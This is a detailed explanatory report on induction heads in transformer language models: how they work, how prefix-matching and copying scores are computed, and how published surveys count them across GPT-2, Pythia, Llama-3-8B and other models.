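# Induction heads across language models: how many there are, which layers hold them, and how the count depends on model size and on the cutoff

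## What is an induction head, and what would a count of them tell us?

An induction head is a component of a transformer language model that continues a pattern by copying. If the text contains token A followed by token B, and A comes up again, the head attends to the earlier B and raises the probability that the model produces B next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic described and named these heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, using two-layer toy models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed them through the training of 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Researchers have since scored the heads of many openly released models and published how many qualify. Interpreting those counts requires knowing what a head does, what makes it an induction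 head, and how many heads a model has in total.

### Inside a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its result to the vector at each position instead of replacing it. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, because later layers can read what earlier layers add. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score for each vocabulary entry, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

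Each layer has a feed-forward network (or MLP), which processes every position by itself, and a set of attention heads, which move information from one position to another. The heads of a layer run in parallel. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the arithmetic for a single head. From the vector at each position the head computes a query q, a key k and a value v, using three learned matrices. For the current position i and every position j up to and including i, it computes an attention weight

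aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights for one position are positive and sum to one. The head then adds

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ W_O

to the residual stream at position i, with W_O a fourth learned matrix, the output matrix. Queries and keys therefore fix where the head reads, and values and the output matrix fix what it carries over. Elhage and colleagues call the two halves the QK circuit and the OV circuit and show that one can study them separately. An induction head needs a particular setting of both.

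### Two heads in sequence

Olsson and colleagues give the example text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". If each word is one token, a model that detects the repetition should predict "sat" next. Two heads in different layers can together produce this prediction.

The earlier head is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the position just before and copies that token's identity into the current position's residual stream. After it runs, the vector at the first "sat" encodes the current token, "sat", and, in a separate part of the vector, the preceding token, "cat".

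The later head is the induction head itself. At the second "cat", its query encodes "cat". Its keys are computed from the previous-token head's output, so the key at each position encodes the token before that position. The query therefore matches the key at the first "sat", and most of the attention goes there. The value at that position encodes "sat", and the output matrix turns it into a higher logit for "sat". If the model then produces "sat", the same steps produce "on" and then the rest of the sentence. When the current token has not occurred earlier, the head attends mostly to the first token of the input and contributes almost nothing.

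Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because the later head computes its keys from the earlier head's output. In the two-layer model they analyzed, several induction heads in the second layer used the output of a single previous-token head in the first.

A single layer cannot do this. In the first layer, the key at "sat" depends only on "sat" and its position, so it carries no information about the preceding "cat". Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so no other head can add that information in time. One-layer models copy more crudely. A head attends to earlier tokens that could plausibly follow the current one, based on the training data, and raises their probability. This helps with familiar pairs of words, but the induction rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never appeared in training.

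Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each key is a learned mixture of the key at its own position and the key one position back, so a head gets the shifted key without needing an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change suddenly got better at using context early in training, which ordinary one-layer models never do. The second layer therefore seems to contribute mainly the shifted key.

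Olsson and colleagues published an outside replication with their paper that measured how well the two-head account fits. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, replaced the attention of previous-token heads in two-layer models with exact attention to the previous token. This avoided 99% of the prediction error that ablating the head (switching it off) would have added. An idealised induction head, which attended only to the first token and to exact matches, avoided about 65%, and letting it also match on two preceding tokens avoided another 10 percentage points. In these small models, the account therefore explains nearly all of the previous-token head's effect on prediction error, but leaves about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained.

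Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, also has a second mechanism for induction, which they call "pointer arithmetic". GPT-2 adds information about position to the residual stream, so an earlier head can attend to the previous A and copy its position number. The later head can then move that number forward by one and attend to the token there, which is B, even though no previous-token head has marked it. Models that keep position out of the residual stream cannot use this mechanism.

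### The definition by behaviour

Elhage and colleagues had recognised induction heads partly from their weights, by checking whether the relevant matrices match tokens with themselves and copy them. Olsson and colleagues found that such analysis becomes much harder in large models with MLPs, and they admitted that the earlier paper had been vague about the exact definition, which covered a cluster of behaviours that tended to occur together. They replaced it with a test of behaviour. The tester shows the model a block of randomly drawn tokens and then the same block again. An induction head is a head with two properties on this repeated random sequence:

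- Prefix matching: the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, or of the last few tokens.
- Copying: the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

The tokens need to be random. In ordinary text, a head might attend to "sat" after "cat" merely because cats often sit, so a simple copying head of the kind found in one-layer models would pass the test. Random tokens have no such regularities, so only the earlier occurrence can guide the head. The definition also doesn't depend on mechanism, so a GPT-2 head that works by pointer arithmetic counts just as one that works by K-composition does.

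Prefix matching and copying are both matters of degree. Olsson and colleagues note in a footnote that the measurements form a continuum, though a clear subset of heads scores far above chance. In their 13-billion-parameter model, a head that copied text literally scored 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying, and one that matched abstract patterns scored 0.94 and 0.69. A third, which attended to the corresponding word across English, French and German sentences, scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying, and they still counted it as an induction head. In their models with more than 16 layers, they also found a few heads with high prefix matching and negative copying scores, which attend to the right token but lower its probability. These heads don't meet the definition, but a survey that measures only attention would count them.

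The distribution of scores was sharper in the small models than in the full-size ones. The gap between induction heads and other heads, which makes counting look natural in a toy model, is therefore less distinct in the full-size models, where a count would be most useful, so the total depends on the chosen cutoff.

### The models and their heads

Surveys need models whose weights anyone can download. They usually use GPT-2 in its four sizes, Pythia (a series that the research group EleutherAI built the same way at many sizes) and Meta's Llama. Newer surveys add OLMo and Qwen. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) lists the dimensions of twelve models, nine of which appear in this report. The number of heads per layer can be calculated from these dimensions by division.

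| Model | Parameters | Layers | Heads per layer | Total heads | Dimension of each head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 117M | 12 | 12 | 144 | 64 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345M | 24 | 16 | 384 | 64 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6B | 48 | 25 | 1,200 | 64 |
| Pythia-70M | 70M | 6 | 8 | 48 | 64 |
| Pythia-410M | 410M | 24 | 16 | 384 | 64 |
| Pythia-1B | 1B | 16 | 8 | 128 | 256 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 384 | 128 |
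| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 128 |
| Llama-2-7B | 7B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 128 |

(Other papers give GPT-2 small 124 million parameters. It is the same model, with the same 144 heads.)

The total number of heads does not simply follow the number of parameters. Pythia-1B has a third as many heads as Pythia-410M and fewer even than GPT-2 small. GPT-2 XL has more heads than Llama-2-7B, which is over four times its size. This happens because a model's designers can split the width of each layer into a few wide heads or many narrow ones. Pythia-1B's heads, for example, are four times as wide as Pythia-410M's (last column). In the Anthropic series studied by Olsson and colleagues, parameters rise nearly fivefold between the 24-layer and 40-layer models, from 2.7 to 13 billion, while heads rise only from 1,152 to 1,600.

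A count alone can therefore be misleading when comparing two models. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) finds an induction circuit of three heads in each of Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B, but that is 2.3% of all heads in Pythia-1B and 1.2% of the 256 heads in OLMo-1B. For GPT-2 small, it reports a range of three to six heads because the count there changes with the threshold.

### What a count could settle

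Olsson and colleagues connect their work to the universality hypothesis, which holds that separately trained models develop the same internal features and circuits. They quote a comparison with anatomy, in which there would be little point in studying animals other than humans and a few domestic ones if every species had a wholly unrelated anatomy. If circuits varied as much, researchers would have to start afresh with each model. Induction heads are a good test case because their definition is exact enough to apply to any transformer. Early evidence was favourable, as Scherlis reliably found the heads in two-layer models, often with one previous-token head and one induction head, and Tom Lieberum used the behavioural criterion to find candidates in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. More recently, *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) reports on a model with latent attention, which compresses keys and values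 through one small shared vector. The previous-token heads are in layers 1 to 5 and all five detected induction heads are in layer 12, so the previous-token heads still come first despite a considerably different architecture.

The same kinds of head recur across models, but an individual head in one model may have no counterpart in another. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models from scratch up to 50 times per design, changing only the random starting point. For each head in one copy, they looked for the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of the other copies. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, and the middle layers were the least stable throughout. Their measure covers attention patterns in general, so it cannot show whether the number of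 induction heads varies between copies. It does mean that a head's position, say the sixth head of layer five, carries little information about any other set of weights, while a count is easier to compare between models.

Counts also bear on whether findings from small models hold for large ones. Most of the detailed causal work is on small models because ablation takes so much compute. Olsson and colleagues estimate that ablating every head in turn takes compute that grows as about N^1.33 for a model of N parameters, and they had no ablations for their full-scale models. Scoring heads on random sequences takes far less compute. They argued from continuity, since all their models with more than one layer form induction heads and look alike on every measurement, but they warned that extrapolating over many orders of magnitude calls for caution. Yin and Steinhardt later found that the relative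 importance of induction heads for learning from examples in a prompt shifts with scale, and they take this as evidence against strong versions of universality. Size may not be the main variable. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares three Pythia models with three from the Qwen2.5 family, in which several heads share one set of keys and values, and finds induction scores scattered over the Pythia models and concentrated in fewer heads in Qwen2.5. Models that agree on induction may still differ on more complicated tasks. For the task of working out who receives something in a sentence with two names, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that models of about one billion parameters differ both in which heads matter and in the type of attention pattern that carries the answer.

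The most practical use of a count is to guide the study of a new model. A researcher who knows roughly how many induction heads to expect, and at what depth, can check a short list of candidates instead of a thousand heads, and can notice when a model is unusual. For example, *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) tested whether models with an extra component that explicitly copies from the context would still learn to copy in the rest of the network. On sequences of 128 tokens, the 1.7-billion-parameter models with this component had 4 induction heads (heads scoring above 0.3), compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models of the same size. They still repeated random sequences almost perfectly at every length tested, while the ordinary models got worse as the distance to the earlier copy grew. In this case, the low count meant that the copying had moved elsewhere in the model.

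## How is every head in a model scored for prefix matching and copying?

Every count of induction heads starts from a score for each head. Olsson and colleagues scored heads separately for prefix matching and copying, the two halves of their definition. Later researchers kept the prefix-matching score but changed the length of the random block, the number of repeats and the averaging, and several dropped the copying score. As a result, the same head can get noticeably different scores in two papers.

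### The prefix-matching score

The prefix-matching score uses only the model's attention weights. To compute it, a tester

1. draws N random tokens from the model's vocabulary,
2. writes the same N tokens again directly after the first copy,
3. runs the model once on all 2N tokens and saves every head's attention weights,
4. goes through the second copy and, at each token, reads the weight that the head places on the token N−1 positions back,
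5. averages these weights for each head.

The offset is N−1 because the earlier occurrence of the current token is N positions back, and the token that followed it is one position closer. A single run scores every head. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so a run with N = 50 produces about five million attention weights, and the score uses 49 of them per head.

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, write the score as

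I = (1/(N−1)) Σ a(i, i−N+1), summed over i from N+1 to 2N−1

where a(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j. The weights at each position sum to one, so I lies between 0 and 1. The sum stops one token short of the end because the last token of the first copy has no successor within that copy. The next token after it is the one that opens the second copy.

Take N = 5 and the sequence A B C D E A B C D E, and suppose a head has these weights:

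| Current token | Position i | Position i−4 | Token there | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | B | 0.90 |
| B | 7 | 3 | C | 0.80 |
| C | 8 | 4 | D | 0.85 |
| D | 9 | 5 | E | 0.75 |

The weights add up to 3.3, and dividing by 4 gives a score of 0.825.

For comparison, a head that spread its attention evenly would place 1/i on each token visible from position i. This averages 0.136 in the five-token example, which is high only because there are so few tokens to attend to. With N = 50, the average of 1/51 to 1/99 is about 0.014, so a score of 0.825 there would be about sixty times that of even attention.

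Heads with other fixed attention patterns score close to zero. A previous-token head attends one position back. A duplicate-token head attends to the earlier copy of the current token, N positions back, and so misses the target by one. The wording of the original recipe can mislead on this point. Since a correction in September 2022, the appendix by Olsson and colleagues has described attention back to tokens that "preceded the same token in earlier repeats". Read literally, this means a head at the second B would have to attend to A. But Olsson and colleagues also define the head as attending to the token that induction would predict next, which is C. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) applies the procedure to OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter model from Meta. Its code, like the formula above, scores attention to the token after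 the earlier copy.

The original recipe also uses more than two copies. Olsson and colleagues draw 25 tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, repeat the block four times, put a start-of-sequence marker in front, and average over ten such inputs. In the fourth copy, each token has three earlier occurrences and therefore three correct targets. Their paper describes the score as the average of all the relevant attention entries, but a literal average could not exceed 0.5. For a block of N tokens, the three scored copies contain N + 2N + 3N = 6N relevant entries, and because the attention weights at each position sum to 1, those entries total at most 3N. Since the paper reports a head that scores 0.94, the calculation must first add up the weights on all the correct targets at each position. The pseudocode by Bansal and colleagues does this and then divides by the number of scored positions,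 3N.

Olsson and colleagues score previous-token heads similarly, but on text from the training data instead of random tokens. The score is the average attention weight from each position i to position i−1.

### The copying score

Olsson and colleagues compute the copying score on a single block of 25 random tokens, as follows:

1. Multiply the head's output at each position (the attention-weighted values after the output matrix) by the unembedding, the matrix that converts the model's final vector into logits. This gives the head's direct effect on the logit of every token.
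2. Subtract the mean of these logits. The softmax function ignores any constant added to all logits, so only the differences matter.
3. Replace every negative value with zero (a function called ReLU), which leaves only the logits that the head raises.
4. Compare the rise of the attended token with the rise of all the tokens in the sample.

Suppose the sample contains only the tokens A to E, the head attends to B, and the centred logits are +3 for B, +0.5 each for C and D, −1.5 for A and −2.5 for E. After step 3, B accounts for 3 of a total rise of 4, a share of 0.75.

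The paper describes the ratio in words and gives its range as 0, when the head raises only other tokens, to 0.5, when it raises only the attended one. It then stretches this range to run from −1 to 1. A plain share would reach 1, so a maximum of 0.5 implies that the attended token enters the denominator twice, once by itself and once as part of the total:

R = r / (r + T), copying score = 4R − 1

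Here r is the rise of the attended token and T is the total rise of all the tokens in the sample, including the attended one. In the example, R is 3/7, or about 0.43, and the copying score is 0.71.

If this reconstruction is right, a copying score of 0 is well above chance, because it means the attended token receives a third of the total rise in logits. An even split among 25 tokens would give each a 4% share and a score of about −0.85. The translating head in their 13-billion-parameter model, whose copying score is only 0.20, would give the attended token 43% of the rise. Because of the ReLU, a head that lowers the attended token's logit and a head that leaves it unchanged both score −1, as long as they raise another token's logit.

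The input for the copying score contains no repeats, so an induction head has no earlier sequence to continue. The score therefore measures the OV circuit, and a head can score highly without doing any prefix matching. The score also covers only the direct path from the head to the logits, so it leaves out any information the head writes that a later layer turns into a prediction.

Bansal and colleagues changed several steps. They use 100 random sequences of between 100 and 892 tokens, convert the logits with softmax before comparing them, and look only at the token that receives the most attention. They compare it with the tokens the head could have attended to at that position and report the plain share, from 0 to 1. A copying score of 0.4 therefore means a share of 0.4 in OPT-66B but, by the reconstruction above, a share of about 0.54 in the Anthropic models.

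### Scoring the weights instead of the behaviour

Before these behavioural scores existed, Elhage and colleagues tested heads using only their weights. For copying, they multiplied a head's value and output matrices by the model's embedding and unembedding matrices. The product has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry is the amount by which attending to one token raises the logit of another. A copying head has large positive entries where the two tokens are the same, and these tend to give the matrix positive eigenvalues. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that stays on the same line.) They summarised the result as the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values, which ranges from −1 to 1. For example, eigenvalues of 3, 2 and −1 give 4/6, or 0.67.

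Olsson and colleagues built a corresponding test for prefix matching. It measures how strongly each head in the earlier layers attends to the previous token on a sample text. For each of these heads, it then computes a matrix for the path from the token embeddings through that head into the keys of the tested head. It adds these matrices, giving more weight to heads that attend more strongly to the previous token, and sums the eigenvalues of the combined matrix. A large positive sum means that the tested head prefers keys whose preceding token matches its own current token.

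Weight-based tests need no random block, so they avoid most of the choices that affect the behavioural scores. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that both behavioural scores correlate well with their weight-based counterparts, which suggests that the random-token test measures the intended mechanism there. But the weight-based test for prefix matching follows only the path through previous-token heads. It can't score heads in the first layer, ignores the MLPs, and would miss a GPT-2 head that found its target by pointer arithmetic. The behavioural score covers all of these cases, so surveys of full-size models use it.

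### How published versions of the score differ

Five later papers each set up the prefix-matching score differently. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, used the four-copy version on Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Yin and Steinhardt used two copies for their twelve models and ran the scoring with TransformerLens, an open-source library for inspecting language models' internals. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, adjusted the attention weights before scoring. The table's even-attention column gives the score, calculated from each design, that a head would get if it put equal weight on all visible tokens.

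| Version | Input | Number of inputs | From weights to score | Score for even attention | Copying score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 25 tokens × 4, after a start marker | 10 | Sum over earlier copies, then average | 0.03 | Yes, −1 to 1 |
| Bansal and colleagues | 25 to 223 tokens × 4 | 100 | Sum over earlier copies, then average | 0.009 | Yes, 0 to 1 |
| Crosbie and Shutova | 50 tokens × 4 | 5 | Sum over earlier copies, then average | 0.016 | No |
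| Yin and Steinhardt | 50 tokens × 2 | 1,000 | Sum, divided by total attention mass | 0.014 | No |
| Bajaj and colleagues | 1,000 common tokens × 2 | One sequence described | Average | 0.0007 | No |
| Feucht and colleagues | Shuffled document tokens × 2, with a line break between | 2,048 | Weights adjusted for value size, read at the last position only | Depends on the value vectors | Causal test instead |

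### Number of copies and length of the block

The number of copies has little effect on the score if the tester sums the weights on all earlier copies, because a head that divides its attention between two earlier occurrences then loses nothing. Attention spread evenly scores slightly higher with four copies than with two (0.016 against 0.014 at N = 50), because later positions have more correct targets. Two copies put slightly more weight on the start of the block, where heads that match several preceding tokens are at a disadvantage. The tokens before the first token of the second copy differ from those before its earlier occurrence, but this affects at most one position in fifty.

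The length of the block matters much more, because N sets both the distance to the target and the number of competing tokens. Attention weights come from a softmax, so every additional token takes a small share of the weight. Suppose a head's match value, the input to the softmax, is 5 higher for the target than for every other token. At position 75, halfway through the second copy when N = 50, the target gets a weight of 0.67. At position 1,500, halfway through the second copy when N = 1,000, it gets only 0.09. The head's preference is the same in both cases, but it would look like a strong induction head in the first test and a weak one in the second. A real head's preference may strengthen or weaken with distance, so the actual drop can be smaller or larger.

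GPT-2 can read at most 1,024 tokens, so it can't take two copies of a 1,000-token block. In a model with 1,024 heads, a 2,000-token input also produces about two billion attention weights to store or process, compared with five million for 100 tokens. Short blocks avoid both problems, but they show only that a head can copy from nearby.

A fixed length also lets a head score well by position alone. If N is always 50, a head that always attends 49 positions back would get a perfect score, whatever the tokens are. Such a head would be unusual, but a fixed length could also raise the scores of heads that tend to attend a certain distance back. Bansal and colleagues vary the length from 25 to 223 tokens, so a head can score well only by following the content. They chose this range because OPT-66B accepts up to 2,048 tokens, and their longest input has 892.

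### The start marker and the attention sink

Many heads place most of their attention on the first token of the input regardless of the text (an attention sink). The prefix-matching score counts this attention as a failure to match. If a head puts 60% of its attention on the first token, its score can't exceed 0.4, even if the rest goes to the right tokens.

Feucht and colleagues correct for this by taking into account how much information the head carries from each token. They multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position and then rescale the results so that they sum to one. Value vectors at resting places like the first token tend to be small, so attention there usually has little effect on the output. Suppose a head places 0.6 on the first token, where the value vector has length 0.1, and 0.3 on the target and 0.1 on other tokens, where the value vectors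 have length 1. The products are 0.06, 0.3 and 0.1, and after rescaling the target's share is 0.65. The raw score at this position is 0.3, so the adjustment more than doubles it. This version gives a better idea of what the head writes, but its scores tend to be higher than raw ones and the two don't belong on the same scale. (Dividing by the attention paid elsewhere, called selectivity, is another way to put a score in proportion.)

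Scores also depend on whether the input begins with a start-of-sequence marker. Olsson and colleagues included one for the prefix-matching score and note in a footnote that without it, some heads that did prefix matching on real data got anomalously low scores on the test sequences. They left it out of the copying score by mistake. The footnote doesn't give a cause, but a likely one is that heads learn during training to attend to the marker by default, so an input without it is unfamiliar. Omitting the marker can make a model appear to have fewer induction heads than it does, so anyone comparing scores between papers should first check whether each paper used it.

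### The choice of tokens

Uniformly random tokens include some that the model barely saw in training. A head may fail to match these because the model never learned a usable vector for them, which would lower the head's score. Bansal and colleagues drop the 4% most common and the 4% least common tokens, and Crosbie and Shutova do the same. Feucht and colleagues shuffle the tokens of a random document from the Pile, a large public collection of training text. This avoids undertrained tokens, but common tokens like "the" still appear many times, each time followed by a different token. The correct target is then ambiguous for a head that matches only one preceding token. Bansal and colleagues avoid this by drawing tokens without replacement, so that each occurs exactly once per copy.

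Natural text makes the earlier match much more ambiguous because common words recur. Lieberum searched GPT-2 and GPT-Neo using a long passage from Harry Potter in which the first paragraph is repeated later. In GPT-2 XL, virtually every token in the repeated paragraph attended to its successor in the original paragraph through head 20 in layer 21. The same was true of head 0 in layer 12 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. On a random block without duplicates, heads that match one token and heads that match several can find the target equally well. In a paragraph with ten instances of "the", a head that matches one token would have to divide its attention among ten successors, while a head that matches several could use the preceding words to find the right one. Natural text therefore favours heads that match longer stretches, and heads that attend to plausible next words without using the repeat may also score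 well.

### Averaging and normalisation

The number of inputs varies widely in the table, but this matters less than it might seem because each input contains many scored positions. Olsson and colleagues use ten inputs and Crosbie and Shutova use five, but both sets contain 750 scored positions. If a head's weight on the target varied across positions with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the positions were independent, the average over 750 positions would have a standard error of about 0.007. With the 50,000 positions that Yin and Steinhardt use, the standard error would be below 0.001. This difference matters only for heads very close to a cutoff.

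Yin and Steinhardt normalise by total attention mass, which in their design is nearly the same as taking an average, so it does little to correct for the attention sink. The weights at each position sum to one, so the mass over the 50 positions of the second copy is 50, and dividing a sum over 50 weights by 50 gives their mean. If the total also included the first copy, a perfect head would score only about 0.5. Yin and Steinhardt's formula includes the last token of the second copy, which the formula by Bajaj and colleagues leaves out, but this changes the result very little.

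Bajaj and colleagues report scores that are harder to explain. Their averages over all heads in a model range from 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.54 for the base version of Mistral-7B, and most heads within a model score about the same. For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the mean is 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.05. By their formula, this would mean that the average head places a third of its attention on a single token 999 positions back. Using blocks of 50 tokens, Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of heads in the closely related Llama-3-8B reach 0.3, and a block of 1,000 tokens should lower most scores. The printed formula probably leaves out a step, such as a rescaling. The ranking of heads may still be sound, but the values can't be compared with those from other papers, and with a cutoff of 0.3, most heads in Llama-3.1-8B would count as induction heads.

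### Why several surveys leave out the copying score

An induction head by definition both matches prefixes and copies, but of the five later papers, only the one by Bansal and colleagues computes the original kind of copying score. Its results are the main reason others dropped that score. In OPT-66B, Bansal and colleagues found a small subset of heads with high prefix-matching scores and a much larger group with high copying scores. They then removed heads in order of importance for 14 language tasks, least important first, and tracked how much of the model's total prefix-matching and copying scores was left. Most of the prefix-matching total remained after they removed 20% of the heads, and it fell steeply only after 40%. The copying total fell quickly and steadily from the start, so even heads that hardly mattered for the tasks contributed a good deal to it.

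Crosbie and Shutova cite this result and argue that prefix matching is enough, because it singles out induction heads while less relevant heads often copy as well. They add in a footnote that their scores are only a proxy for behaviour and that confirming a true induction head requires analysing its mechanism. Their argument fits the copying score, which measures what a head would copy from any position and so is likely to be high for many heads that attend somewhere other than the induction target.

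That makes copying a poor criterion on its own, but it could still help as a second filter after prefix matching. Olsson and colleagues found that heads with positive prefix-matching scores were more likely to have positive copying scores, especially when their prefix-matching scores were highest. Dropping the copying score therefore changes little at the top of the ranking, although the few heads that suppress the right token stay in the count.

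Feucht and colleagues replace the copying score with a causal test. They build a prompt in which a random block appears twice, with an additional random token after the first copy, so the model should predict that token at the end. They also build a corrupted prompt whose first half consists of different tokens, so the model has nothing to copy. They then run the model on the corrupted prompt, but insert the output that a single head produced at the last position of the intact prompt. The score is the increase in the probability of the correct token. Unlike the original copying score, this test measures copying during induction and includes any effects that pass through later layers. In Llama-2-7B, it correlates with their version of the prefix-matching score at r = 0.63, so the two measures agree on many heads but not all. The causal test requires a separate run for every head, or 1,024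 per prompt in Llama-2-7B, while the attention-based score requires only one.

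## Which models have been surveyed, and how many induction heads were found?

Scoring every head takes little compute, but few surveys report how many heads pass a stated test. Most publish a heatmap with one cell per head, or label a fixed number of top-scoring heads as induction heads. The clearest figure for a model of several billion parameters is for Llama-3-8B, where about 31 of 1,024 heads have a prefix-matching score of 0.3 or more. Most counts published since 2024 fall between 1% and 4% of a model's heads, although the surveys used different criteria.

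### The first surveys

Olsson and colleagues ran the first large survey, which covered 34 models: six attention-only models with one to six layers, six models with MLPs and the same depths, copies of these twelve trained only on internet books, six full-scale models, and four models for the smeared-key experiment, two of which are ordinary controls. The small models have 12 heads per layer, or 12 to 72 in total. The full-scale models have between 32 and 1,600 heads.

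Each small model was saved 200 times during training and each full-scale model 14 or 15 times, and every head in every saved copy was scored for prefix matching. In the small models, which were trained on about 10 billion tokens, induction heads formed abruptly after about 1 to 3 billion. Each model was trained only once, so the survey can't show how much the number of induction heads would vary between training runs of the same model.

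Olsson and colleagues plot these results with one line or dot per head and don't give totals. The plots for the larger models are hard to count from because each shows 100 heads as solid dots and the rest as translucent ones. The 100 were sampled at random with a bias toward high-scoring heads, so induction heads are overrepresented among the solid dots. The full-scale models also contain some "local" heads, which can attend only to a fixed window of recent tokens. Depending on the window's size, some of these heads may be unable to reach an earlier copy. Anthropic hasn't released the models, so outside researchers can't recount the heads.

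In a replication published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Tom Lieberum searched GPT-2 and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo and found "potential induction heads" mostly from the middle layers onwards. He doesn't say how many he found, and his text names only the two that followed the repeated Harry Potter paragraph. His interactive web page shows the attention of every head and its effect on the logits. Among the 2022 replications, the closest to a count is Scherlis's remark that his two-layer models often had a single induction head.

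The survey that covers the most models is *Induction Mosaic* by Neel Nanda, a co-author of the Anthropic paper. Nanda computed prefix-matching scores on repeated random tokens for the heads in about 40 open models. He drew one heatmap per model, with the layer on the horizontal axis, the head's index within the layer on the vertical axis, and the score shown by colour. The collection includes several small models that Nanda trained for interpretability research, some without MLPs and some with MLPs that use one of two activation functions.

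The mosaic shows that high-scoring heads appear in many separately trained models, and roughly where they are, but it doesn't provide a count. Heads that score 0.25 and 0.35 have almost the same colour, so two people counting bright cells in the 1,200-cell map of GPT-2 XL could easily reach different totals. The text beside the heatmaps also gives no cutoff or block length. Nanda labelled every model with its name in EasyTransformer, the library he later renamed TransformerLens, so anyone can load the same model, recompute the scores and count the heads above any value.

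The two heatmaps that Bansal and colleagues published for OPT-66B, one for prefix matching and one for copying, also come without a number.

### Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B

Crosbie and Shutova report that about 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B have a prefix-matching score of 0.3 or more. The model has 32 layers of 32 heads, so this is about 31 of 1,024 heads, or between 26 and 35 if they rounded to the nearest whole percentage. Some heads score as high as 0.98.

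A score of 0.3 is about 19 times what a head with evenly spread attention would get on Crosbie and Shutova's input. They don't claim a gap in the scores at 0.3, and they describe heads above it only as having "a degree of specialisation in prefix matching". They give a share only for 0.3, so readers can't tell how many of the 31 heads score close to 0.98 and how many score just above 0.3.

Crosbie and Shutova don't report what share of InternLM2-20B's heads score above 0.3, or the highest score. The model has 20 billion parameters and 48 layers of 48 heads, or 2,304 heads in total. They print its heatmap in an appendix and note that, as in Llama-3-8B, heads with notably high scores appear in various layers. They chose this model for its strong results on a test of finding one fact in a long text, a skill they compare to what induction heads do. A count would show whether such a model has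 unusually many induction heads.

For their ablation experiments, Crosbie and Shutova switched off the 1% and 3% of heads with the highest scores, or about 10 and 31 heads in Llama-3-8B and about 23 and 69 in InternLM2-20B. In Llama-3-8B, the 3% set matches the heads that score at least 0.3. In InternLM2-20B, the 69 heads are 3% of the total, and the number that score at least 0.3 could be smaller or larger.

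### Surveys that fix the number in advance

Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads of twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. These were seven Pythia models, the four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama-2-7B. The table of models above gives the dimensions of nine of them. The other three are Pythia-160M (144 heads), GPT-2 large (720 heads) and Pythia-2.8B (1,024 heads). In each model, Yin and Steinhardt treated the top 2% of heads by score as the induction heads.

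Yin and Steinhardt needed sets of comparable size because they wanted to compare induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output summarizes the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Most heads in a model score low on both measures, and they wanted to separate the meaningful heads from this long tail. They took the 2% rule from an earlier study of function vectors.

The rule suits that purpose, but it can't be used to count a model's induction heads, because the number it selects depends only on the model's total number of heads. It selects 1 head in Pythia-70M, about 3 in Pythia-1B, 8 in Pythia-410M, 20 in each of the three models with 1,024 heads, and 24 in GPT-2 XL. It would also select 20 heads from a 1,024-head model with untrained weights, which does no induction.

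A head at a high percentile of induction scores may still do little prefix matching. Yin and Steinhardt find that in most models, function-vector heads are at about the 90th to 95th percentile. In Llama-3-8B, only 3% of heads have an induction score of at least 0.3, so a head at the 95th percentile scores below 0.3.

Other researchers also fix the number in advance, at very different levels:

- Feucht and colleagues examine the top 64 "token copier" heads in Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, which is 6% of the heads in a 1,024-head model. Since only about 31 heads in Llama-3-8B reach 0.3 on the measure that Crosbie and Shutova use, more than half of any 64 heads there must score below it.
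- *The Readout Shortcut* (2026), a study of how small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models produce the answer to an arithmetic problem, compares sets of 20 heads. Its test sequences contain only digits, operators and common mathematical tokens, and it multiplies the prefix-matching score by a copying score. The best head in its Gemma model scores 0.44, which can't be compared with 0.98 in Llama-3-8B because the scale is different.
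- Bajaj and colleagues switch off between 1 and 300 heads in order of induction score. In Llama-3.1-8B, 300 heads are nearly 30% of the total.
- *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) studies language models that transcribe speech. It ranks heads by their average prefix-matching score over 40 sequences and identifies the top k as induction heads, so the experimenters set the number.

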